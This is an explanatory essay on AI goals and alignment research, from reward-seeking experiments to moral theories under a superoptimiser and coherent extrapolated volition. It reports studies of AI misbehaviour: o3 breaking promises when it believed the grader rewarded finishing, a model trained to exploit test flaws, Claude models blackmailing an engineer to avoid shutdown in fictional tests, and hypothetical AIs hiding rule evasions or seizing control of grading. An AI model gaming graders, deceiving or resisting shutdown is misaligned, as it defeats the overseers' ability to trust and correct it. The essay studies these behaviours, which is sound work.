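Some of the inferred values were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' stated preferences varied greatly with the format of the questions. When they let GPT-4o express no preference between lives in different countries, it usually did. A forced choice can make a slight tendency look like a firm ranking, even if the model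 would never act on it.

Mazeika and colleagues also found a pattern that fits badly with a fixed goal. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers closely matched hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Larger models fitted this pattern better than smaller ones.

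Suppose a machine divides the value of any reward by 1 + 0.1t, where t is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a year, because the later payment is worth only 1,500 ÷ 2.2 = $682 to it now. If both payments are five years further away, they are worth $143 and $183, so it prefers to wait for the larger one. Once those five years have passed, it will prefer the $1,000 again. It has a clear ranking at every moment, but it doesn't stick to its plans. Nobody followed a model for five years to see whether it would reverse its choice, so this evidence too comes only from stated preferences.

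The researchers also asked models to rate futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. Larger models rated the more drastic reversals lower, as one would expect from Omohundro's argument. Mazeika and colleagues noted that this didn't show models actively resisting changes to their values.

### Consistent mistakes and random ones

We can also learn about a machine's goals from its mistakes. If it is pursuing the wrong goal, it should keep erring in the same direction. Suppose the right answer is 10. One machine always answers 13, while another answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9. The first machine's error is all bias, because it misses by the same amount every time. The second machine's error is all variance, or random scatter, because its answers average 10.

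In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this distinction to study Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. They gave the models science and general-knowledge questions, software bugs to fix, and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each. They measured "error-incoherence", the share of a model's error that comes from variance.

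Longer reasoning and longer sequences of actions went with a higher share of random error. Because harder questions take longer to answer, the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer answers were still much less consistent, but about equally accurate. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they tended to be less consistent, although this trend was noisy.

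In another experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate an optimiser that takes repeated steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the models learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it consistently.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of future AIs may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They point out that a general system with many possible behaviours is very hard to make into an optimiser, and that almost none of the possible systems are optimisers. But the share of all possible systems that are optimisers is weak evidence about the systems that training produces, especially if companies train them hard to complete long tasks. Turner's calculation, which points in the other direction, has the same weakness.

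Error-incoherence also measures random error as a share of total error, so it can rise while a model becomes far more reliable. Suppose a model's total error falls from 40 to 4 while the random share rises from 50% to 75%. Its random error falls from 20 to 3. The model is more "incoherent" by this measure, but it would be much better at carrying out a plan.

Some random error is also easy to remove. When the researchers averaged several answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. A machine can't average over actions it can take only once, but it can often check a plan before acting. The models in the study are also much weaker than today's best.

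The results are least informative about the danger in the paperclip example. The tests had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believed that the models' training objectives fitted those tests well. They worried that if developers train a very capable model towards the wrong objective, that mistake will become the main source of error, because the others will shrink. Although the study is good evidence that models of that generation often failed without following any plan, it gives little reason to think that a machine with a badly chosen goal would fail to pursue it.

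### A goal that training could spread

Reinforcement learning could give a model one goal that applies to many tasks. A program called a grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer hopes the model will learn to do each task well, but it might instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that.

Seeking reward and following the developer's intentions lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends, which makes them hard to tell apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred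 honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

They tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in the same training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
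|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had already broken its promise at close to the higher rate before it saw the documents. So it could become much more honest, but mostly when it believed honesty would score well.

A similar change appeared in morally neutral choices. The researchers taught models that the grader preferred one style of code and users or developers preferred another. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader. This is some of the best evidence that training can spread one motive across tasks, because the same sensitivity to the grader appeared in both honesty and programming style.

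Training a model to cheat made the effect stronger. The researchers measured a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The results don't show that a finished product would behave like this, since developers normally add safety training. The strength of the trend also varied between tests. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as dependent on context, so a model might think about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation. Their measure also can't distinguish a model that values a high score for its own sake from one that seeks a high score to protect another goal.

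More varied training may make such a general motive more likely. Suppose a developer has 10,000 training attempts. If all of them are on one game, a trick that works only in that game can earn reward 10,000 times. If the developer spreads them evenly over 1,000 games, a trick that works in only one game can earn reward only 10 times. In both cases, the habit of working out what the grader scores highly can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts.

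Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on real training runs. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

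*Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with a simpler model. Even if reward-seeking is rare at first, enough variety can make it dominate by the end of training. The relationship is close to a power law, so each tenfold drop in the initial frequency of reward-seeking multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

Trying to do what the developer intends is also a general strategy that would earn reward in most environments. It earns less than pleasing the grader only when the grader makes mistakes. If the grader rewards the wrong thing in 1% of 10,000 attempts, pleasing the grader has an advantage in 100 of them. Training in varied environments therefore doesn't by itself determine which general motive a model will learn. Better grading would reduce the advantage of pleasing the grader, but a model that aimed to please an accurate grader would be very hard to tell apart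 from one that shared the developer's aims.

### How far character training spreads

Developers also try to give their models a stable character, with values that apply in every situation. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads research on the inner workings of models at Anthropic, so this is an insider's judgement, though the update gives no single figure for how far the effects spread.

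A model can learn to behave well on a test without learning a value that it applies elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used tests built on fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on one of these tests to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but didn't improve results in separate audits.

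One difficulty is that the same training examples can fit several goals. Højmark and colleagues describe an agent that other researchers had rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both goals produced the same behaviour in training, so the difference could only appear in a new level with the coin somewhere else.

A model's earlier training can influence which goal it learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values they were supposed to have, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents. This gives developers another way to influence a model's goals, but it also means that nobody can infer those goals from the examples alone.

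A single utility function may describe a capable AI poorly. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, proposes describing language models as collections of cognitive patterns, which are computations that particular contexts activate and that training makes more or less influential. One pattern might make a model check its code carefully, while another makes it apologise to an angry customer. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* goes further and doubts that machine learning naturally produces agents with one unchangeable goal. On that view, instrumental convergence might still occur, but not in the form early writers expected.

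These patterns could still become more unified. Højmark and colleagues found one pattern, a habit of pleasing the grader, becoming more influential across several kinds of task. So a model's behaviour could become more consistent across situations even while its developers' efforts to give it good character have only narrow effects, because the motive that spreads may not be the one they were trying to teach.

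A model whose only goal was to please its grader would be an odd kind of fixed-goal maximiser, because its behaviour would change whenever the developer changed the grading. That would make it easier to redirect than a paperclip maximiser, as long as it believed someone was still grading it. If it believed nobody was, its developers would have little basis for predicting what it would do. If it wanted a high score badly enough, it might try to take control of the grading, which is the kind of behaviour that Muehlhauser and Helm set aside when they defined the superoptimiser.

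## Which moral theories go wrong when one unstoppable optimiser applies them?

Muehlhauser and Helm doubted that an AI pursuing a good moral theory would be much safer than one pursuing paperclips or high scores from a grader. They explained why with a thought experiment called the Golem Genie. An unstoppable genie says it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone tells it. Nobody can change the principles afterwards.

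In some stories, the golem of Jewish folklore does exactly what people tell it to, with results they never wanted. In one version it polishes a dish until the dish is as thin as paper. The genie is dangerous because it combines superpower, the ability to reshape anything by methods people would not expect, with literalness, which means it follows the exact specification of a rule or value even where a person with common sense would stop.

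### Six ways to make a machine moral

Hedonistic utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm thought a superoptimiser with this goal might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each repeating a single intensely pleasant experience. The outcome would depend on how the programmers defined pleasure. According to research that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. A machine using that definition could alter our brains so that lying motionless on the ground felt wonderful. If the programmers counted any reward signal as pleasure, the machine could run trillions of simple programs that each raised a number as high as possible.

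Negative utilitarianism aims to minimise suffering, and the surest way to end human suffering is to kill everyone painlessly. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this objection in 1958.

Under a third theory, the goal is to satisfy people's desires. But one person's desires are often inconsistent, and different people's desires conflict, as when two runners both want to win the same race. A superoptimiser might find it easier to change people's desires than to satisfy the ones they have. For example, it could satisfy everyone by making them want only to lie on the ground.

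Programmers could instead give the machine rules, such as "do not harm humans". If the rule is separate from the machine's goal, it is an obstacle to that goal, so the machine might delete the code that contains the rule or build a second machine without it. If following the rule is the goal, the machine has no reason to evade it, but the programmers have to define "harm" and "human". Defining harm as pain in the nervous system raises the same problems as pleasure. Rules can also conflict, and sometimes every available action, including doing nothing, harms somebody.

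Finally, a machine could learn moral principles from examples. Muehlhauser and Helm retell a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. The network did well on the first set of photographs, including some it had not seen in training, but failed on a new set. It had learned to recognise the weather, because the photographs with tanks in the first set came from a sunny day and those without from a cloudy day. The story may be a legend, but the same problem occurred with the video-game agent that learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

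| Approach | What needs superpower | What needs literalness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | Creating trillions of minds or altering every brain | Treating the programmers' definition of pleasure as complete |
| Minimise suffering | Killing everyone before anyone can resist | Counting a world without people as a success |
| Satisfy desires | Rewriting what people want | Giving artificial desires the same weight as the original ones |
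| Rules outside the goal | Outwitting the people who enforce the rules | Ignoring the purpose of a rule when its wording leaves a gap |
| Rules inside the goal | Imposing a mistaken definition on the whole world | Applying the definition where it is obviously wrong |
| Principles learned from cases | Creating situations unlike any in the examples | Nothing; the machine has learned the wrong principle |

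In each case, the machine's overwhelming power turns a local mistake into a global one. Its literalness can mean two different faults. One is applying a poor definition, as when a machine drugs everyone because its programmers defined pleasure badly. The other is lacking a person's willingness to abandon a theory when following it has terrible consequences. A machine that kills everyone to end suffering may be applying negative utilitarianism correctly, in which case a better definition of suffering would not save anyone.

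Muehlhauser and Helm listed thirteen moral theories that they had no space to examine, and invited readers to test them. The list includes virtue ethics and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off. They expected Kant's ethics to fail too, but didn't work through the case. They were more hopeful about value extrapolation, which would aim at what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

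### What happens when one value is missing

A goal can be dangerous even if everything in it is worth having. Suppose people value two things, x and y, and have 100 units of resources to split between them, so x + y = 100. The true value of an outcome is √x + √y, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The best split is 50/50, which is worth 14.14.

If the programmers forget about y and tell the AI to raise only x, the damage depends on how many units the AI can shift.

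| Units shifted from y to x | x | y | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.14 | 0 |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | 14.07 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 70 | 30 | 13.84 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 90 | 10 | 12.65 | 1.49 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 4.14 |

An AI that can shift 10 units from y to x does almost no harm, because near the best split the gain in x nearly makes up for the loss in y. Shifting the first unit causes a net loss of only about 0.0007. As y runs out, each remaining unit becomes more valuable, and shifting the last one causes a net loss of 0.95, over a thousand times as much. A mistake in the goal that is trivial in a weak machine therefore becomes serious in a strong one.

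A weak machine with an incomplete goal can do good. If the split starts at 20/80, shifting 10 units to x raises the true value from 13.42 to 13.84, but an AI that shifts everything to x lowers it to 10. Developers who test the goal in a weak system could therefore conclude that it is sound, even though it would do great damage in a stronger one.

The worst-case loss depends on how the two values combine. With √x + √y, more than two-thirds of the value survives when y falls to zero. If people needed both things, so that the true value was √x × √y, shifting 10 units would lower it from 50 to about 49, but shifting everything would lower it to zero.

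*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, the world has several attributes that people want more of, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the AI has a fixed goal that covers only some of those attributes. Optimising that goal for long enough makes people arbitrarily badly off if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The square-root example doesn't meet the second condition, because y can't fall below zero, so the loss stops at 4.14.

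An imagined system that recommends content to users illustrates the model. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but the system's goal includes only revenue and engagement. The total value of the four rises at first, then levels off and falls steeply. It eventually falls below its starting point whichever two of the four are in the goal.

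Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed two ways to avoid the loss. The first is for the AI to leave every attribute omitted from its goal exactly as it found it, so that any gain by its own measure is a real gain. This is hard to arrange when nobody can list what has been left out. The second is for people to keep updating the goal to cover whatever currently matters most to them. This works if the AI wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't obstruct the updates. A superoptimiser with a fixed goal obstructs updates by definition, and probably changes the world too quickly as well. The theorem's result therefore depends on the goal being fixed as well as incomplete.

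People might leave something out of a list of their values because they don't know those values very well. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two women from photographs. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking the men to explain their choice. Very few noticed, and some gave reasons that didn't fit the face they had originally chosen, such as "I like her smile" when that woman had looked solemn. If people can be wrong about why they made a choice a few seconds ago, a list of everything they value is unlikely to be complete.

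The website If Anyone Builds It discusses a superintelligence that shares every human value except a liking for novelty, and so makes everyone repeat the same "best" day forever. But *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* calls this outcome implausible, because engineers skilled enough to get everything else right could almost surely have prevented it. The missing-value argument is strongest as a warning against trusting a goal just because it worked well in a weaker system.

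### Duties can be dangerous too

D'Alessandro (2024) argued in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an AI can follow a respectable moral theory and still be unsafe, and that several standard deontological, or duty-based, theories carry this risk. Duty-based theories look like a natural way to keep a powerful AI from killing people for the greater good because they forbid some harmful acts even when the results would be good.

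On moderate versions of these theories, causing harm is much worse than failing to provide an equal benefit. This explains why it is wrong to kill one person to save another, though it may be permissible to kill one to save a million. But the same principle can count against having children. Suppose harms count ten times as much as benefits, and a typical life contains 100 units of pleasure and 20 of pain. Creating that life scores 100 − 10 × 20 = −100, so it is wrong, even though the person would be glad to be alive. If harms counted only double, the score would be +60. But as D'Alessandro points out, the closer the two weights are, the closer the theory comes to simply requiring the best outcome.

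An AI that accepted this conclusion, known as anti-natalism, would not necessarily hurt anyone. Most duty-based theories require each agent to avoid doing wrong itself, but don't require it to stop others by any means available. The AI might just refuse to help people have children, or switch itself off. D'Alessandro describes two ways it could still be a threat.

Duty-based theories might lead the AI to harm people now to prevent its own future wrongs. Some philosophers think an agent may break a duty now to avoid breaking it many more times later. An AI that accepted this view might expect people to use it to settle other galaxies, which would create perhaps 10²³ new lives. If it expected to wrong enough of these new people, it might conclude that disabling the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive today is the lesser wrong.

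The other way is persuasion, which duty-based theories generally allow if it is honest. An extremely persuasive AI might only need to convince a few leaders that humanity should stop reproducing, and those leaders could then persuade or force everyone else.

Other duty-based theories have similar problems. Under contractualism, acts must follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Nobody can consent to being born, so an AI might conclude that having children imposes harm without consent, and dismiss people's objections as unreasonable. Under another family of theories, the deaths of a million people are no worse than the death of one. Some supporters of these theories would flip a weighted coin to decide whether to save a larger or a smaller group. D'Alessandro calculates that, given a choice between human extinction and the death of half the population, the coin flip would result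 in extinction one time in three.

If the programmers tried to remedy this with an absolute rule against killing people, they would have to decide how much risk of death to allow. Almost every action carries some tiny risk of causing a death, so banning all such risk would leave the AI unable to do anything. If they allowed risks below one in a million, they would also need a way to rank the actions above that limit. Otherwise an AI forced to choose between a thousand deaths and human extinction would have no basis for preferring the thousand deaths.

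D'Alessandro's scenarios require an AI that has great power and applies its moral theory literally. Most people who learned that their moral theory favoured human extinction would take this as evidence against the theory, but the AI in these scenarios doesn't. It also has to accept several disputed steps in a row, such as the claim that it may use force to prevent its own later misuse. D'Alessandro doesn't estimate how likely that is or claim that all moral rules are dangerous. He shows that a rule against causing harm can lead to enormous harm when followed with complete confidence.

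### No ranking of populations satisfies everyone

An AI that controlled the future would also affect how many people ever lived and how well off they were. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that no goal could rank all such futures without breaking some principle that most people find compelling. He drew on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The reasoning behind one of them is easy to follow with numbers:

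- World A has 1 million people, each with a very high welfare of 100.
- World B raises their welfare to 101 and adds 99 million people whose lives are barely worth living, with a welfare of 1. Everyone who was already there is better off and the new lives are worth living, so B seems no worse than A.
- World C has the same 100 million people as B, but each has a welfare of 3. The average in B was only 2, so C has a higher average and total, with no inequality. C seems better than B.

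If B is no worse than A, and C is better than B, then C must be better than A. But many people think it is much worse to replace a million wonderful lives with 100 million that are barely worth living. Anyone who accepts all three judgements has cyclic preferences, like the machine in the money pump.

A machine with a utility function can't have such a cycle, so it must reject at least one of the judgements. If it maximises total welfare, it prefers C, and would prefer an even larger population of people with welfare barely above zero if that raised the total. If it maximises average welfare, it prefers A, but it may also prefer adding a few tortured people to adding many people who are slightly less happy than everyone else, because the larger group can lower the average more.

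An AI that learns its values from people still has this problem. If people make all three judgements and the AI turns their answers into a single consistent ranking, the ranking will contradict at least one of the judgements. Eckersley therefore proposed that AIs making important decisions about people's lives should be uncertain about their own goals. An AI could treat some outcomes as impossible to compare, much like the machine that had no preference between paperclips and staples. Or it could assign probabilities to different rankings.

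The uncertainty would have to be substantial. Every consistent ranking of the three worlds contradicts at least one of the three judgements, so their probabilities of being wrong must add up to at least 100%. At least one judgement must therefore have a one-in-three chance or more of being wrong. This minimum falls as the cycle gets longer, to one in six for a cycle of six judgements.

Eckersley also conjectured that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower others, while agents that are uncertain about what is right will usually tolerate others. He compared such certainty to the moral certainty behind many totalitarian movements. He didn't prove either conjecture. Uncertainty can also leave an AI with no clear way to act. It could ask people for guidance, do nothing, or choose at random, but Eckersley thought none of these was ideal.

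The theorems are also weaker evidence of disaster than they may appear. They prove that every complete ranking has some implication many people dislike, but not that every ranking would lead to a terrible future. Some philosophers accept that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small, very happy one. Disagreement about such implications matters much more if one machine can settle it permanently for the whole universe.

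### The weakest premise

Muehlhauser and Helm never set out their argument as numbered premises. Danaher (2013), in a two-part analysis for the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, did it for them. He began with a general argument for doom, which assumes that a superintelligent AI would be vastly more powerful than people and would probably have goals that conflict with theirs. Someone might answer that we could just give the AI the best moral theory available. Danaher's second IEET article reconstructs Muehlhauser and Helm's reply roughly as follows:

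1. If strict obedience to the best available moral theory would have disastrous consequences in some cases, a superintelligent AI with that theory would probably bring them about.
2. Even the best available theories have at least one such consequence.
3. So a superintelligent AI would probably be dangerous even if it had the best available moral theory.

Danaher called the second premise the keystone. Nobody can prove it for every theory, because philosophers could always think of a new one. But he judged that Muehlhauser and Helm's examples supported it well enough to make the proposed answer look naive. He also asked whether philosophers set too high a standard, since they often reject a theory over a single strange case.

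The first premise looks weaker, because a theory can have a terrible implication in a case that never arises. Muehlhauser and Helm mention a duty to keep promises so strict that you must go to lunch with a friend instead of helping a dying stranger at a car crash. That is a serious flaw, but few people face this choice, and following the rule in every other case would not end civilisation.

The premise is much more convincing for a theory that tells an AI to maximise something. A maximiser searches for the outcome with the highest score, which is often where the theory and common sense disagree most. A world full of identical blissful minds would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but it is an obvious target for a machine that maximises pleasure.

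Danaher suggested defending the high standard on the grounds that a sufficiently powerful AI might eventually be able to bring about any physically possible world, so its moral theory must not go wrong in any of them. But being able to create a situation isn't a reason to create it. An AI that only follows rules may have no motive to seek out the cases where the rules fail, unless its rules require it to prevent wrongdoing everywhere. The first premise is therefore strong for maximising theories and much weaker for theories that only limit what an agent may do.

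It also relies on the AI taking its goal literally, an assumption Danaher didn't feel qualified to judge. He mentioned a critic who thought that discussions of AI risk ignore how people develop software. Developers might abandon a system that kept doing bizarre things. This is a good reply if the bizarre behaviour appears while people can still turn the system off, but it is less reassuring if an incomplete goal works well until the AI becomes powerful.

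### Would a superintelligence question its own goal?

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, gave a different reason to doubt that an AI would apply its goal literally. They argued that the usual case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, an AI would need a superhuman level of general intelligence, the broad kind that people have. But the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal. People can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, and sometimes change them. Müller and Cannon saw no reason why an AI with superhuman general intelligence would be unable to do the same.

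They imagined a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. To become dangerous, it would have to think beyond the board and realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. They asked why a program that can think that widely could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. A program that thought only about the board would not realise this, but it also wouldn't plan to take over the world.

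The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agreed that a superintelligence could think about its goals. But he argued that it would normally judge any new goal by its present one and reject it, as the paperclip factory's machine would reject a limit on how many paperclips it makes.

An optimiser that would normally protect its goal may sometimes have reason to change it. In one of Häggström's examples, a stronger AI threatens to destroy a paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it finds, but offers to preserve a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser adopts a new goal. The maximiser accepts because changing its goal leads to more paperclips.

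Häggström also distinguished considering a statement from believing it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but would conclude that it isn't. Likewise, the Go player could understand the claim that killing people is bad. If "bad" means "likely to reduce the number of games I win", it might reject the claim. If "bad" means "against the Ten Commandments", it might accept it and answer, "Yes, but so what".

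This reply would fail if there were objective moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would make the agent act on them. Häggström called the combination of these three disputed claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubted it but couldn't rule it out, and he admitted that his defence was partly circular, because it assumed that an AI could have a stable final goal.

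Even if the Tall Order were true, people might not be safe. If hedonistic utilitarianism were objectively true, a superintelligence that discovered this might convert everyone into matter that produces pleasure more efficiently. Häggström quotes Bostrom's compromise, in which machines would convert almost all of the accessible universe but leave the Milky Way for people and other animals. A person could reasonably prefer this compromise even if it wasn't the morally best outcome.

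Häggström has the better argument about a true superoptimiser. If a machine judges every possible change by its current goal, more intelligence won't make it choose a different goal for moral reasons. But this follows from how he describes the machine, and gives little evidence that developers will build one. An AI whose behaviour comes from many competing patterns might change a great deal after thinking about its goals, as people sometimes do. It could change for the worse as easily as for the better, so Müller and Cannon's argument doesn't show that such an AI would be safe.

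### Understanding without caring

One part of Muehlhauser and Helm's Golem Genie is out of date. The genie recognises only precise specifications, but today's language models handle vague instructions well, and their developers write guidance for them in ordinary language. If someone asks a model whether "make people happy" means drugging everyone, it will answer that it doesn't, and probably mention consent and the value of real achievements.

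Some critics had long argued that a literal-minded superintelligence makes no sense, because a machine that understood people well enough to outwit humanity would hardly misunderstand a simple request. This is a good objection to the idea of a machine that sincerely believes people want to be drugged, but it doesn't apply to a machine that knows they don't and has a goal that gives their wishes no weight. In a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky insists that his argument was always about what a superintelligence would want, and that he never claimed it would struggle to understand human values.

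An AI that cares about what people mean, as well as understanding it, would help some of the six approaches more than others. A rule inside the goal benefits most. If an AI aims to follow the intended meaning of "do not harm humans", nobody has to define harm perfectly, because the AI can use its knowledge of what people mean. Hard cases would remain, but the AI would no longer make obvious mistakes. The same applies to a badly worded definition of pleasure or desire.

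Understanding people better doesn't help when the theory itself is the problem. An AI that faithfully pursued negative utilitarianism would know that people don't want to die, and might kill them anyway because their deaths would prevent more suffering. If people imposed a rule that wasn't part of the AI's goal, better understanding could even make things worse, because an AI that knew why they had imposed it would also know what they would watch for and could hide its evasions more effectively.

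The problem with learning from examples also remains, in a different form. A model may learn the right concept of honesty but the wrong motive for being honest. In the experiment with OpenAI's o3, the late version kept its promise far more often when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a failure to understand honesty can't explain the broken promises. The main difficulty has moved from describing human values to making an AI act on them, including when it believes nobody is checking.

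## Can such an optimiser be given values that are safe?

Even if developers solved that problem and could make an AI pursue any goal, they would still have to choose the goal, and with a superoptimiser they would get only one try. Some researchers therefore want to give the AI a method for working out what people value, instead of a finished moral theory. Others would make it maximise less strongly, or leave it unsure enough about its goal to accept correction.

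### What people would want if they knew more

Muehlhauser and Helm argue that an AI shouldn't just serve whatever people want now. In their example, Mary wants to eat cake but also wishes she didn't want it. They favour ideal-preference theories, which hold that what matters is what people would want under better conditions, for instance if they knew all the relevant facts and had the desires they wish they had. Value extrapolation means working out those wants and making them the AI's goal.

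They list six advantages of extrapolating people's values. It would use people's considered wishes instead of their passing ones, and it would leave room for moral progress after the AI is switched on. It might also make each person's values consistent, simpler and precise enough for a machine, and bring different people's values closer together. The last four are hopes about how the process would turn out.

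*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal of this kind. In its simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. His "volition", meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes largely agree.

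An extrapolation can be unreliable because nobody can predict what Fred would decide, or because his wishes contradict one another. It can also end up too far from Fred's present views for him to understand. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. He thought this would be a good reason to stop people destroying all the cheesecake, but a poor reason to make anyone eat it. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would call a programmer or shut itself down.

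Muehlhauser and Helm ask whose values the AI should extrapolate. Yudkowsky's answer was everyone alive. He imagined terrorists who were programming a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future, and asked what advice he and they would give each other. Neither side would accept the other's moral code, but both might agree to include all of humanity and to correct for their own mistakes. Extrapolated humanity could then decide whether to include chimpanzees.

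A group with the power to decide who else counts may decide in its own favour. Yudkowsky answered this kind of pessimism by pointing out that our standard for calling people cruel or selfish also comes from human minds, so extrapolating from those minds could recover it. But the extrapolation wouldn't necessarily strengthen that standard and weaken the cruelty. Yudkowsky thought it would bring out the best in human nature, though he admitted he wasn't sure.

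People's values might also fail to converge. Yudkowsky imagined that Fred came from a remote people who had never heard of AI, and would need years of education before he could say how to build one. Different possible versions of Fred would learn different things in those years and would probably write different AIs. Which version counts depends on the procedure. Muehlhauser and Helm thought the phrase about growing up together was especially open to challenge.

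Some researchers hoped neuroscience would help find consistent human values to give an AI. The brain seems to have several systems for valuing things, including one that plans towards goals and an older one that repeats whatever worked before. If people's inconsistencies come mostly from the older system, the planning system might contain a more consistent set of values for the AI to start from. But someone would have to decide that only the planning system counts, even though people's habits are sometimes kinder than their plans.

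Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting procedure, so the programmers wouldn't have to get every detail right. It would work out what procedure people would really want and then replace itself with that. If extrapolated humanity wanted no such AI, the AI would shut down. This is an improvement on a fixed list of principles, but it works only if the starting procedure can detect its own faults. Yudkowsky joked about a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from the waving of its leaves. Fred would object, but that procedure couldn't detect his objection.

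He also considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But a good future might horrify a judge from the present. Many Americans in 1800 would have been appalled by interracial marriage, and might have vetoed the year 2000 because of it. A judge tolerant enough to accept such surprises might also accept a real disaster.

Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends CEV only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI on complicated targets. Today's developers are far from having that confidence.

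### Turning preferences into a formula

Preference utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld used Bayesian inference, the standard method for updating probabilities on evidence, to try to define the theory precisely enough for a machine. In a companion essay on the website Reducing Suffering, he argued that it suits machines better than its rivals. Programmers would define what it means for something to have a preference and let the AI find out the rest, instead of listing what people value.

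For example, suppose an AI thinks it equally likely that Anna prefers the stairs and takes them 90% of the time, or that she doesn't care and takes them half the time. It then sees her take the stairs three times in a row. The chance of this is 0.9³, or 0.729, if she prefers the stairs and 0.5³, or 0.125, if she doesn't care. The AI should now be about 85% confident that she prefers them, since 0.729 ÷ (0.729 + 0.125) ≈ 0.85.

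But Anna might take the stairs either for exercise or because she is afraid of lifts. If both motives would lead her to take them 90% of the time, no number of trips will show which one she has. The difference matters if the AI is deciding whether to make the lift safer or remove it. A definition of preference therefore has to include assumptions about which explanations are more likely before any behaviour is observed.

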